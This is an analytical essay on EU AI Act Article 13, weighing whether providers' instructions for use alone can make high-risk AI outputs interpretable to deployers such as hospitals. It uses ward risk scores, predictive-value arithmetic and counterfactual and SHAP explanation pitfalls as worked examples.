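# Can documentation alone make AI systems transparent to the organisations that use them?

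## What must AI suppliers disclose, and to whom?

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence did not build it themselves. A hospital, for example, buys a system that flags patients at risk of getting worse, and a nurse on the ward sees a score of 0.7 beside a patient's name. To use the score sensibly, the nurse needs to know at least what it stands for and how often scores like it turn out wrong. The supplier learned some of this while building and testing the system, but the hospital knows very little of it when it signs the contract. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the suppliers of certain systems to pass on what they know, usually in a written document.

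### Roles under the Act

The Act assigns duties by role. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) counts six main roles, including importers and distributors, but two matter most for transparency. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark, whether for money or free of charge. A deployer is a person or body that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The company that sells the risk score is a provider and the hospital is a deployer. A hospital that uses such a tool built by its own engineers is both a provider and a deployer.

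A nurse who uses a hospital's AI system is neither its provider nor its deployer under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat employees who act under an organisation's instructions and control as part of that organisation, not as separate deployers. The guidelines are not binding and deal with another article of the Act, but they interpret the same definition. So when the Act refers to enabling deployers to interpret outputs, the deployer is the hospital, even though the nurse does the interpreting. A provider can inform the hospital fully, and the nurse may still never receive the information. Article 26 leaves that last step to the hospital, which must assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

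The patient is an affected person: someone about whom the hospital uses the system's output. The Act uses this term without defining it.

The strictest product requirements apply only to high-risk AI systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. Annex I lists older product laws, such as those on medical devices and toys. It covers AI that is itself a product under one of these laws, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside check before sale. The hospital's system most likely qualifies under Annex I. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), an explanation of official guidance on medical devices, most AI devices that need a notified body (an independent organisation with official authority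 to assess products) are high-risk. Software that informs treatment decisions usually needs a notified body.

### What Article 13 requires

*Article 13*, as published by the European Commission, sets out providers' duty towards deployers. The first of its three paragraphs requires providers to build systems that are "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The type and degree of transparency depend on what the provider and deployer need to meet their other obligations. For deployers, these include following the instructions, overseeing the system and monitoring how it runs.

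The second paragraph requires every high-risk system to come with instructions for use, digital or otherwise, containing information that is "concise, complete, correct and clear" as well as relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers. Conciseness and completeness are in tension, and the provider has to find the balance because the article sets no template, maximum length or test of whether readers have understood.

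The third paragraph lists the minimum contents. The instructions must name the provider, give its contact details and state the system's intended purpose. Article 3 defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies, with its context and conditions, in the instructions, the sales materials and the technical file. It defines performance as the system's ability to achieve that purpose, so the provider's own description determines the use by which others will judge the system. If the instructions describe a tool for adult wards, scoring children falls outside the intended purpose, though the provider must still warn of risks from misuse that it could reasonably foresee.

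A second group of entries covers performance. Providers must state the accuracy they tested for and that deployers can expect, the metrics they used, the system's robustness and cybersecurity, and any known or foreseeable circumstance that may affect these. For the ward, that might mean the share of deteriorating patients the score correctly flags, the share of its alarms that are false, and a warning that both figures worsen when blood results arrive late. When appropriate, providers add results for particular groups of people, and specifications for the input data or relevant facts about the training and testing data. They must also describe foreseeable circumstances in which using the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

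The next entries cover any technical ability of the system to supply information that helps explain a result, any information deployers need to interpret results, and the measures for human oversight, including technical measures that make outputs easier to interpret. The hospital might learn that the screen shows which measurements pushed a score up, or that 0.7 is a rank among patients and not a 70 per cent probability. The remaining entries cover changes to the system that the provider planned in advance, the computing resources it needs, its expected lifetime, maintenance and software updates, and how to collect, store and interpret its logs.

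Of these entries, providers must always state purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and oversight measures. The entry closest to the nurse's need, information that enables deployers to interpret the output, is required only "where applicable". Paragraph 1 has no such qualifier, and whether good instructions alone can satisfy that paragraph's duty is disputed.

The reasons for the article are in the Act's *Recital 72*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law. The recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, responds to the opacity and complexity of some AI systems. It aims to help deployers choose the right system, understand how it works, evaluate it and grasp its strengths and limits. The instructions therefore have at least two audiences inside one hospital, the committee that compares products before purchase and the staff who later work with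 the scores. Under the recital, providers should write for the needs and foreseeable knowledge of their target deployers and add examples where these help, for instance of uses that the provider rules out.

### Four kinds of document

Instructions for use are one of several documents that describe AI systems. Some of the information in these documents goes only to regulators or software developers, though it is easy to assume that hospitals receive it too.

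| Document | Main readers | Purpose | Does the AI Act require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | Deployers | Proper use of the system and its outputs | Yes, for high-risk systems (Article 13) |
| Technical documentation | Authorities and notified bodies | Checking that the system complies with the law | Yes, for high-risk systems (Article 11) |
| Model card | Developers and others choosing a model | Judging whether a model suits a task | Not as such; usually voluntary |
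| System card | Researchers, customers and the public | Reporting an AI laboratory's tests and safety measures at release | Not as such; usually voluntary |

The technical documentation is much more detailed than the instructions for use. *Article 11*, in the European Commission's text, requires providers to prepare it before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date, so that authorities and notified bodies can assess compliance. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* lists the contents: the general logic of the system, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, the origin of the training data, signed and dated test reports, the reasons why the chosen performance measures suit the system, and a plan for monitoring it after sale. The file must also include a copy of the instructions for use. But Article 13 gives the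 hospital no right to see the test reports, so the hospital can read that the score is 85 per cent accurate but cannot check where the figure came from.

A company can take over the provider's role by putting its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifying one, and it is then entitled to more than an ordinary deployer. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the law that amended the Act in July 2026, contains a new version of Article 25. This version requires the original provider to hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes and, where relevant, give technical access for testing. A provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Article 13 gives ordinary deployers no comparable chance to test.

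Model cards come from research rather than legislation. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed that a short document accompany each trained model. It would state the model's intended uses, the data and measures used to evaluate it, and the results for each group, such as age or skin type, since a good average can hide poor results for some people. Even a perfect card describes only the trained model, whereas a hospital buys a whole system, in which somebody has also chosen the alarm threshold, the data feed and the screen layout. System cards are longer reports, sometimes well over a hundred pages, that laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish when they release a new model. Much of their content concerns dangerous capabilities and safeguards. A hospital that uses a product built on one of these models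 may find useful background there but is unlikely to find guidance on its own patients.

### Notices and explanations for other people

"Transparency" in the AI Act also covers duties that have little to do with interpreting a score. Article 50 is mainly about telling people when they are dealing with AI. Providers of chatbots must design them so that users know they are talking to a machine, and providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output as artificial. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some published texts, and must tell people when they are subject to an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system.

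In July 2026 the European Commission issued what its website calls *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (European Commission, 2026). These are easy to confuse with Article 13, which is headed "Transparency and provision of information to deployers", but they concern Article 50 and do not interpret Article 13. The Commission states in them that compliance with Article 50 does not replace or limit obligations under other provisions. The guidelines do overlap with Article 13 in their aims, since the Commission also mentions avoiding overreliance (accepting a wrong output that the user could have rejected) and helping people calibrate their trust. But telling people that a machine produced something does not tell them how often the machine is wrong.

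The nurse's score probably requires no notice. Under the guidelines, the chatbot rule does not cover decision-support systems that show users an output but do not let them interact with the system. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act* that certain interactive systems meant only for trained health professionals are also exempt, because these users obviously know they are using AI.

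Article 86 covers what deployers must disclose to the people affected by their decisions. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain clearly what role the system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. A rejected job applicant, for example, could have this right. A hospital patient may not, since medical devices usually become high-risk through Annex I. The exception is a tool that also serves a use in Annex III, such as emergency triage. Where the right applies, it makes Article 13 more important, because an employer that cannot interpret a ranking will struggle to explain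 a decision based on it.

### When the duties begin

Article 13 does not yet bind anyone. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the stand-alone systems of Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law of July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Lawmakers delayed them because technical standards, guidance and the national supervisory authorities were late. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 as planned, though generative systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Article 86 also kept its date of 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* page. Since the rules that classify systems as high-risk start later, it is unclear how much anyone could claim under Article 86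 before December 2027.

Many systems will stay outside Article 13 even after those dates. The European Union exempts high-risk systems that reached the market before the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole model line, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before that date may go on selling identical ones. A private hospital could buy a risk score in 2029 whose provider does not have to supply instructions under the Act, though medical device law has its own rules on instructions. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

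The duty may also be narrower for regulated products. A new Article 2(13), in the amending law that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, allows limits on specific requirements, including those in Article 13, where product law already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. Article 13 does not apply directly to cars, aircraft or, since July 2026, machinery. Lawmakers are to write corresponding requirements into the separate laws on those products.

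The duty has not started, so nobody can yet study how Article 13 instructions work in practice. The available evidence concerns similar material: medical device instructions, product labels, model cards and texts that researchers wrote for experiments.

### What "documentation alone" means

Documentation alone means that a provider gives the deployer an accurate text and does nothing else to help it understand the system's outputs. The hospital in the example would receive accurate instructions covering everything listed in Article 13. The provider would not train the staff, test the score on the hospital's own patients or display an explanation beside it on the nurse's screen. The hospital could still do some of this at its own expense.

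Assuming that the text is correct deliberately favours documentation, since real documents have gaps and errors. Everyone agrees that a false manual misleads. The harder case is a nurse who has an accurate manual and still cannot tell what to do about a score of 0.7.

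## Does EU law accept instructions alone?

Suppose the provider of the risk score sends the hospital accurate instructions but does not change the system itself. Whether the provider has complied with Article 13 depends on how the article's first two paragraphs relate. Paragraph 1 requires providers to build systems whose output deployers can interpret, and paragraph 2 requires instructions for use. One interpretation, the instructions reading, is that a provider satisfies paragraph 1 by writing good instructions. The other, the design reading, is that paragraph 1 imposes a separate duty about the system, which no document can fulfil. No court has had to choose between them, because the article does not apply before December 2027.

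### The instructions reading

The best textual argument for the instructions reading comes from paragraph 3. In the European Commission's text of the article, the list of possible contents for the instructions includes information to enable deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This entry repeats the goal of paragraph 1 almost word for word. Lawmakers would hardly have included it if they thought written information could never enable anyone to interpret an output.

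A neighbouring entry requires providers to describe the system's technical ability to supply information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". Lawmakers therefore seem to have expected that some high-risk systems would lack this ability and still be legal. Paragraph 1 also requires only an appropriate degree of transparency, so a provider can argue that a modest degree is enough for a simple tool.

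Instructions are also a familiar part of EU product law, including the law on medical devices. Buyers know what to look for in them, and an authority can check a document against a list more easily than it can judge whether a system's operation is transparent.

*Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025) makes a detailed case for relying mainly on documents. Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, wrote the report for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, and it discusses the Act as adopted. Amazon, Microsoft and Booking.com were among the members that supported or contributed to the project, though the think tank states that they bear no responsibility for the report.

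The argument depends on a distinction between two levels of interpretability. A system is interpretable in the broad sense if people understand how it generally works and what it does well or badly. It is interpretable in the narrow sense if they understand why it produced a particular output, for instance which change in a patient's measurements would have lowered the score. Schnurr argues that information that makes a system interpretable in the broad sense can generally satisfy the Act's requirements on interpreting outputs as well, because people can use it to infer something about a single result. A nurse who has read that the score depends heavily on breathing rate can guess why a breathless patient scores high. Providers could supply this information by extending model cards to cover risks in more detail and explain how the software around the model processes data.

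Schnurr accepts that documents may not be enough in some fields, where deployers may need models simple enough for people to follow, or extra explanations of each output. Schnurr also recommends that deployers report problems to providers, who would then update the instructions. In this account, documents are the default, and regulators and standards bodies would work out the exceptions for each field.

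### The design reading

The main evidence for the design reading is that paragraph 1 concerns the system itself. It requires providers to make the system's operation transparent through the way it is "designed and developed", and a manual does not change how a system operates. Paragraph 2 then requires instructions to accompany the system, which suggests that the system must already be transparent and that the instructions are an additional requirement. If instructions were enough, paragraph 1 would seem to add nothing to paragraphs 2 and 3, and lawyers generally avoid a reading that makes a provision redundant.

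Someone who thinks instructions are enough could argue that paragraph 1 states the goal and the other two paragraphs state the means. Paragraph 1 would still have a purpose, because authorities could use it to judge how good the instructions have to be. But this argument does not explain why lawmakers used engineering terms to set a standard for writing.

Recital 72 also separates design from instructions. In the version that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, one sentence calls for systems designed so that deployers can understand how they work, and the next calls for instructions. The recital later uses the phrase "Transparency, including the accompanying instructions for use", so the instructions are only one part of transparency. A recital cannot create a duty by itself, but courts use recitals to interpret the articles.

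Paragraph 3 also gives some support to the design reading. Its entry on human oversight, which covers technical aids to interpretation, has no "where applicable", and it presupposes that the provider has built such aids for the instructions to describe.

The qualifier "where applicable" on the other entries proves little, because it limits what the instructions must contain and does not change paragraph 1. If the ward's screen showed "about 3 in 10 patients with this score deteriorated within a day" instead of 0.7, the instructions would need to add very little about interpretation. On the design reading, the qualifier covers cases like this one, in which good design has made the written explanation unnecessary.

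Academic support for the design reading is older than the Act. In *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities*, Kiseleva, Kotzinos and De Hert (2022) commented on the Commission's proposal of April 2021. They examined ten EU laws that require transparency and found that none defines it. The laws associate it with activities ranging from storing records to explaining information and making sure that the recipient understands. They therefore concluded that transparency is a broad principle, which providers achieve through measures such as interpretability, traceability, record-keeping and the provision of information. They fully supported the proposed duty to supply instructions but did not want transparency to become a single activity carried out only to meet a legal requirement.

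Kiseleva and colleagues were partly arguing about what the law should become, so their paper is indirect evidence of what the final text means. Their broad view can also help providers. If nobody can fully explain how a model reaches its results, the provider can still point to other measures, including good instructions.

*Get Your Act Together* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023), by two computer scientists and a legal scholar at the University of Edinburgh, also works from the 2021 proposal, with some later amendments. It distinguishes explanations that people receive before using a system from explanations of an output the system has already produced. It classifies the instructions for use as the first kind, and for the second it cites Article 14, which mentions "interpretation tools and methods". A manual can explain how the risk score generally works, but not why tonight's patient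 scored 0.7, because the provider wrote it before that patient arrived. According to the paper, the proposal seemed to require both kinds of explanation.

The phrase about tools remains in the adopted Act, so this argument still applies. Another of their points is now somewhat weaker. The 2021 proposal required that overseers be able to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of a system, which Gyevnar and colleagues called surely impossible for black-box models, whose inner workings people cannot follow. The adopted text requires only that overseers "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", which written information is much more likely to achieve.

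The design reading also does not require every provider to install explanation software. Gyevnar and colleagues themselves warn computer scientists against treating the law's broad aims as engineering specifications. The required change may be small. If nurses tend to read a score of 0.7 as a probability when it is a rank, the provider can explain this on page 12 of the manual or have the screen show "higher than 70% of patients on this ward". Only the second option changes the design, and it would cost little.

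The wording of Article 13 better supports the design reading, which matches the recital and explains why the article has a separate first paragraph. How much design is enough remains open, because the article gives no measure of "sufficiently transparent". The provider of a simple score that adds up points for pulse, temperature and age might reasonably say that the system is already transparent and only needs instructions.

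### Risk management, oversight and the deployer's duties

A provider must also comply with the rest of the Act, and three other articles, including Articles 9 and 14, affect how far it can rely on a document. The Commission's consolidated text shows no marked change to Articles 9, 13 or 14 from the July 2026 amendments.

The European Commission's text of *Article 9* requires providers to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and its fifth paragraph sets out the measures in order. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as is technically feasible. For risks they cannot eliminate, they must then add mitigation and control measures where appropriate. Last, they must provide the information required by Article 13 and, where appropriate, train deployers. Product safety engineers usually work in the same order, for example by fitting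 a guard to a saw before adding a warning label.

If a nurse could read the 0.7 as a probability instead of a rank and delay treatment as a result, that mistake is a risk to health. A clearer display would reduce the risk and is plainly feasible, so under this order a warning in the manual would not be enough.

Article 9 leaves room for documentation. It covers only risks that providers can reasonably reduce through development, design "or the provision of adequate technical information", which makes information a legitimate way of dealing with risk. It also allows some risk to remain if someone, initially the provider, judges it acceptable. It does not cover outputs that are hard to interpret but harmless. Providers must test their systems to find the most appropriate measures, so one could argue that a provider relying on a warning should test whether people understand it, although the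 article does not explicitly require this.

Article 14, on human oversight, is harder to satisfy on paper. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, providers must design systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". The duty also extends to individuals. The people whom the hospital assigns to oversee the system, who may well include the nurse, must be able to:

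- understand its relevant capacities and limitations and monitor how it runs;
- remain aware that people tend to rely on such outputs too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

A document can largely satisfy the first two items, but it cannot supply a stop button. Whether it can satisfy the item on interpretation is disputed. Overseers must be able to interpret outputs correctly, taking into account, for example, the tools and methods "available", and a provider could argue that this word creates no duty to build any tools. Paragraph 3 of the article would support that argument, because it allows the provider to build in oversight measures when technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The provider of the risk score could thus write in the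 instructions that a doctor must review every score above 0.6, and leave the rest to the hospital.

Article 14 also requires all of these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". But its wording about interface tools is hard to reconcile with a provider supplying only a text. Even if instructions alone satisfied Article 13, the provider would probably still have to build something under Article 14.

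Article 26 gives the instructions legal force. The European Commission's *Article 26*, in wording that predates the July 2026 amendments, requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system according to the instructions. They must also monitor the system on the basis of the instructions, and use the information from Article 13 for any data protection impact assessment that privacy law requires.

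This gives some support to the reading that instructions alone are enough, since lawmakers made them central to what the deployer does. But Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend use, and to inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, if it has reason to think that using the system according to the instructions may create a serious risk. Lawmakers evidently foresaw that a hospital could follow its instructions and still put patients in danger.

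Article 26 also comes close to providing a test. The right degree of transparency depends on what deployers need to meet their own obligations, most of which are in Article 26. The question is therefore whether the hospital, using the instructions, can oversee the system competently, check the input data under its control and notice when something goes wrong. If it cannot, the provider has fallen short on either reading. The wording of the Act cannot settle whether hospitals can do these things with a document, because that depends on the people using it.

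### Who bears the responsibility?

Because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, the provider can use them to assign work to deployers. For example, it might require a clinician to independently verify every score. The hospital then has to find the clinicians, and if a nurse acts on a wrong score, the provider can cite that instruction in its defence. This is a serious objection to relying on documents, since a provider can add a warning at almost no cost, and the hospital may have to spend a great deal to comply with it.

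Some deployers do not realise that they have any duties under the Act. One practitioner who prepares organisations for it writes in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that deployers commonly believe compliance is the vendor's job. This is one adviser's experience, not a survey, but it suggests that a provider can pass responsibility to a deployer without the deployer noticing.

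The reply is that only deployers know their own setting, such as how many nurses work the night shift, how late the laboratory sends its results and how ill the hospital's patients usually are. The Act reflects this. Article 9 requires providers to consider the "presumable" context of use, which is all they can know. Article 26 makes deployers responsible for the relevance of input data under their control and leaves them free to organise oversight with their own staff.

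I think the reply succeeds for some tasks and fails for others.

The hospital's knowledge of the ward justifies giving it tasks such as deciding who responds to an alarm at night, but not tasks that depend on knowledge of the model, because the hospital cannot inspect the provider's tests. Nor does it excuse the provider from removing risks through better design, which Article 9 of the AI Act puts before giving instructions.

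Instructions can also move responsibility towards the provider. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes written guidance on automatic explanations for this purpose, so that providers have to state what users may conclude. Much depends on what the provider writes. An instruction to "use clinical judgement" leaves the nurse with the whole problem, whereas the provider can be held to account for a statement that 3 in 10 patients with a score of 0.7 deteriorated during testing.

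### Secrecy and cost

Providers have commercial reasons to prefer documents. Schnurr points out that detailed facts about a model or its test data could reveal trade secrets. A summary protects those secrets and keeps the instructions short, but Schnurr adds that it must keep enough detail for deployers to draw meaningful conclusions. In *AI and how to use it*, Martinelli (2026) favours more disclosure. Martinelli reads the AI Act alongside EU law on digital content and product liability, finds the duties to inform users scattered and unclear, and argues that together they support a broad interpretation.

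Changing a system can also reduce its accuracy. Schnurr argues that models people can follow step by step are often less accurate than the best black-box models, because a simpler model captures less of a complicated reality. Some researchers deny that any general trade-off exists, and newer interpretable models have narrowed the gap. Schnurr notes that specialised interpretable models can do relatively well on tabular data, which is data in rows and columns. A score based on pulse, temperature and blood results uses such data, so the loss of accuracy on the ward might be small.

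Providers claim too much when they cite the trade-off against all design measures. It is a good argument if the design duty means replacing the model, but a very weak one if the duty means labelling a number properly on a screen.

Secrecy can weaken the documents themselves. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a hypothetical recruitment system. The system extracts information from CVs, scores applicants against the job description and produces a shortlist, from which human recruiters choose. Several of these stages use a language model from an outside supplier. The company that builds the system must comply with Article 13, but the supplier may keep secret much of the information the company needs to do so.

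The provider then struggles to gather evidence that it complies, and the employer that uses the system struggles to oversee it. Punzi and colleagues analysed legal requirements and a simplified example, so they did not measure how often this happens. Their reasoning is still hard to dispute, because a provider cannot document what its supplier has not told it.

### Standards, guidance and self-assessment

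Most providers will look for a harmonised standard rather than interpret Article 13 themselves. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that turns the legal requirements into detailed specifications. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the subject explains that European standards organisations develop these at the Commission's request. Providers do not have to use them, but a provider that follows an officially listed standard is presumed to comply, while one that interprets the Act for itself risks getting it wrong.

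The Commission has asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for standards on transparency and on human oversight, among other subjects. As late as December 2025, a single draft covered logging, transparency and human oversight. The work now has three parts:

| Part | Subject | Latest published state |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft sent to members for comment, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft |
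| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft, edition of September 2026 |

The first part of the draft framework is CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the third is available from DIN, the German standards body, as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). A separate CEN-CENELEC draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers the subject of Article 9. None of these drafts gives a provider a presumption of compliance, which requires a finished standard that has been officially listed.

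The transparency part matters most for choosing between the two readings. The summary in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry describes terminology, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. That may limit how much the standard can settle, because it has to suit both a hospital's risk score and an employer's CV filter. Schnurr argues that the need for explanations differs between fields and calls for field-specific standards.

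Speeding up the standards may also leave disagreements unresolved. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional measure for delayed AI standards. If the public comment stage ends with a positive result, the two organisations can skip the final vote, and the committee deals with any comments in the next version. So if a critic objected that a draft accepted documents too readily, the first edition might still be published unchanged.

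Gyevnar and colleagues had earlier worried that industry has considerable influence in the standards bodies and that these bodies lack expertise in human rights. They predicted that the bodies would favour transparency that demonstrates compliance over transparency that helps users. If they are right, the final standard could come closer than the Act does to accepting instructions alone.

In its guide to Article 13, Spain's supervisory agency for AI takes the opposite view, treating instructions as an addition to design measures (AESIA, 2025). The guide lists ten measures for designing and developing systems under paragraph 1. For example, providers should choose the simplest model that reaches the necessary accuracy, and have the system show what would have changed a result. For paragraph 2, the guide lists only one, a channel through which users can get information on using the system.

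One of the guide's examples is a system that decides on financial aid for families. AESIA does not consider the system transparent if the responsible official cannot find out which criteria led to a refusal and the family receives only a "no". The guide is not binding and is meant for use until harmonised standards arrive. Its definition of transparency is also stricter than the Act's, because it requires that everyone who creates or interacts with a system can fully understand it. Article 13 requires systems to be sufficiently transparent to deployers, so a provider could do less than the guide recommends and still comply.

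For many systems, the provider will be the first to judge whether these requirements are met. Before sale, every high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43*, in a version that does not yet include the July 2026 amendments, sets out who does the assessment. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, education and credit scoring, providers assess their own systems without a notified body. Biometric systems need a notified body unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that the product law already requires, where a notified body may also examine compliance with Article 13.

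The hospital's risk score will therefore probably face an outside assessor, who can ask whether the provider did anything to make the design itself transparent. The provider of a CV filter can decide that the law accepts instructions alone, approve its own manual and start selling. An authority may disagree later, but by then employers will be using the system. The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to areas such as hiring, but it must first consider how well self-assessment has worked.

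## What does interpreting an output require?

The AI Act requires that deployers be able to interpret an output, but it does not define "interpret". For the nurse looking at a score of 0.7, it could mean knowing what the number stands for, how likely it is to be right on this ward, or why the system gave it to this patient. The provider writes the instructions before it has seen the ward or the patient. This hardly limits how well it can explain what the number stands for, but it can explain less about how reliable the score is on the ward, and even less about why a particular patient received it.

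### The meaning of the output

The provider decides what a score means when building the system, so the meaning is the same for every patient. The instructions need to state which event the score concerns (death, for example, or a transfer to intensive care), over what period, and whether the number is a probability, a rank or a position on some other scale. Because this information is the same in every hospital, a paragraph written in advance can supply all of it.

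Ranks need a little more explanation. If 0.7 means "higher than 70% of patients on this ward", a patient's rank can fall just because sicker patients have arrived. Similarly, in hiring, the top-ranked applicant in a weak field may be a poor match for the job. Punzi and colleagues, who studied a hypothetical recruitment system, suggest asking providers whether deployers have tools to interpret both an applicant's match score and the ranking of all applicants. A manual can explain the difference between the two in two sentences. Recruiters may still misread the ranking, and Punzi and colleagues also ask how providers check for this, for instance with surveys after deployment.

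### Reliability in a particular hospital

Suppose the system gives an alert instead of a score. In the provider's tests, it flagged 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and the instructions report both figures accurately. But a nurse who sees an alert wants to know how likely the patient is to be ill. This is the positive predictive value, the proportion of alerts that are correct, and it depends on the share of patients who are ill.

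| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill patients | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts (80% of the ill) | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts (10% of the healthy) | 90 | 98 |
| All alerts | 170 | 114 |
| **Share of alerts that are correct** | **47%** | **14%** |
| Ill patients among those without an alert | 20 of 830 | 4 of 886 |

Hospitals A and B have the same instructions, and the instructions are accurate. In Hospital A, nearly half of the alerts are right, so it may be reasonable to send a doctor to every flagged patient. In Hospital B, six out of seven alerts are false, and doctors who went to every flagged patient might soon stop going.

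A defender of documentation has a good reply, which is that the provider can print the calculation. If *p* is the share of patients who are ill, the positive predictive value is

0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*))

and a small table of results for different values of *p* would spare the staff the algebra. A hospital that knows its own *p*, perhaps from last year's records, could then look up the answer.

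This works only if the 80% and 10% rates also hold in that hospital. If Hospital B mostly sees patients in the early stages of illness, when signs are fainter, the system may flag fewer than 80% of them. Nobody can learn this from the manual, so somebody has to test the system on Hospital B's patients. The rates can also change after the system is released.

Better screen design does not remove the problem. The display "about 3 in 10 patients with this score deteriorated within a day" is much clearer than 0.7, but the figure depends on which hospitals' data the provider used. If it comes from hospitals where 10% of patients deteriorate, the right figure for a hospital where 2% do is about 7 in 100, even if the score is equally good in both places at separating patients who deteriorate from those who do not.

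The law does not clearly require providers to deal with this. Article 13, in the European Commission's text, covers foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy, so a provider that reports a positive predictive value should warn that it varies with the share of patients who are ill. A provider that reports only the 80% and the 10% could argue that it has nothing to add, since neither figure changes merely because illness is rarer, but its customers would need the warning just as much.

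### The reason for a single output

Knowing the reason for an output helps a nurse catch some mistakes. If a high score comes from a recorded pulse of 190 and the patient's pulse is plainly normal, a sensor has probably slipped.

The manual for a simple model can explain its outputs in advance. If the system adds two points for a fast pulse, one for fever and one for age over 65, anyone with the table of points can work out why a patient scored 4. Nobody can do this for a model that combines a hundred decision trees. Providers of such models can run a second algorithm that explains each output afterwards. Günther and colleagues propose written guidance to accompany these automatic explanations and examine two widely used kinds, counterfactual explanations and SHAP values.

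### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case in which the model would have decided differently. In an example from Günther and colleagues, a bank's system refuses a loan to a 32-year-old woman who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank explains that her balance is too low and suggests that she raise it to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34.

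The plan can fail even if the explanation is correct. The algorithm found that a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $14,000 would get the loan. When she reapplies, she will be two years older and earn more, and the model might treat that combination differently. She probably also assumes that a balance above $14,000 would be at least as good, but the explanation does not establish that either. The loan officer who has to advise her faces the same uncertainty.

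Ordinary models can break these assumptions. Günther and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on Californian income data. In one case, a counterfactual gave a favourable prediction, but increasing working hours further made it unfavourable again. They accept that a bank might be unlikely to use such an erratic model, but argue that the applicant cannot tell whether it does.

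### SHAP values

SHAP, a method inspired by game theory, divides a prediction among the facts that went into it. It starts from the model's average prediction over many patients. It then fills in one patient's facts one at a time, while the remaining facts still vary as they do among other patients, and records how far the prediction moves at each step. The size of a step depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. The resulting contributions always add up:

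prediction = average prediction + contribution of age + contribution of blood pressure + …

Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease in a 43-year-old patient. The SHAP value for age is −0.22, so age pulls the patient's prediction below the average. To see whether this is typical, the doctor looks at a plot of many patients' SHAP values for age. Most values lie between about −0.3 and −0.1 around age 43, and they are near zero at age 53. It seems to follow that this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53.

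Predicted risk can fall with age even when the plot for age rises, because the plot shows only one term of the sum and the other terms can change with age too. Suppose that ten more years raise the contribution of age by 0.05 but lower the contribution of exercise-induced chest pain by 0.15. The predicted risk then falls by 0.10.

Günther and colleagues found a case like this in the model behind the doctor's plot. They took one patient, whom they do not identify as the 43-year-old, and the 50 most similar patients. Among these patients, the SHAP values for age rose with age. But when they changed only the first patient's age and reran the model, the prediction fell. The contribution of exercise-induced chest pain varied between 0.3 and 0.5 among patients who all had it, so it evidently depended on other facts about them, possibly including age. In a different model, some patients had positive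 SHAP values for age and others had negative ones, although they were almost the same age and similar in other ways.

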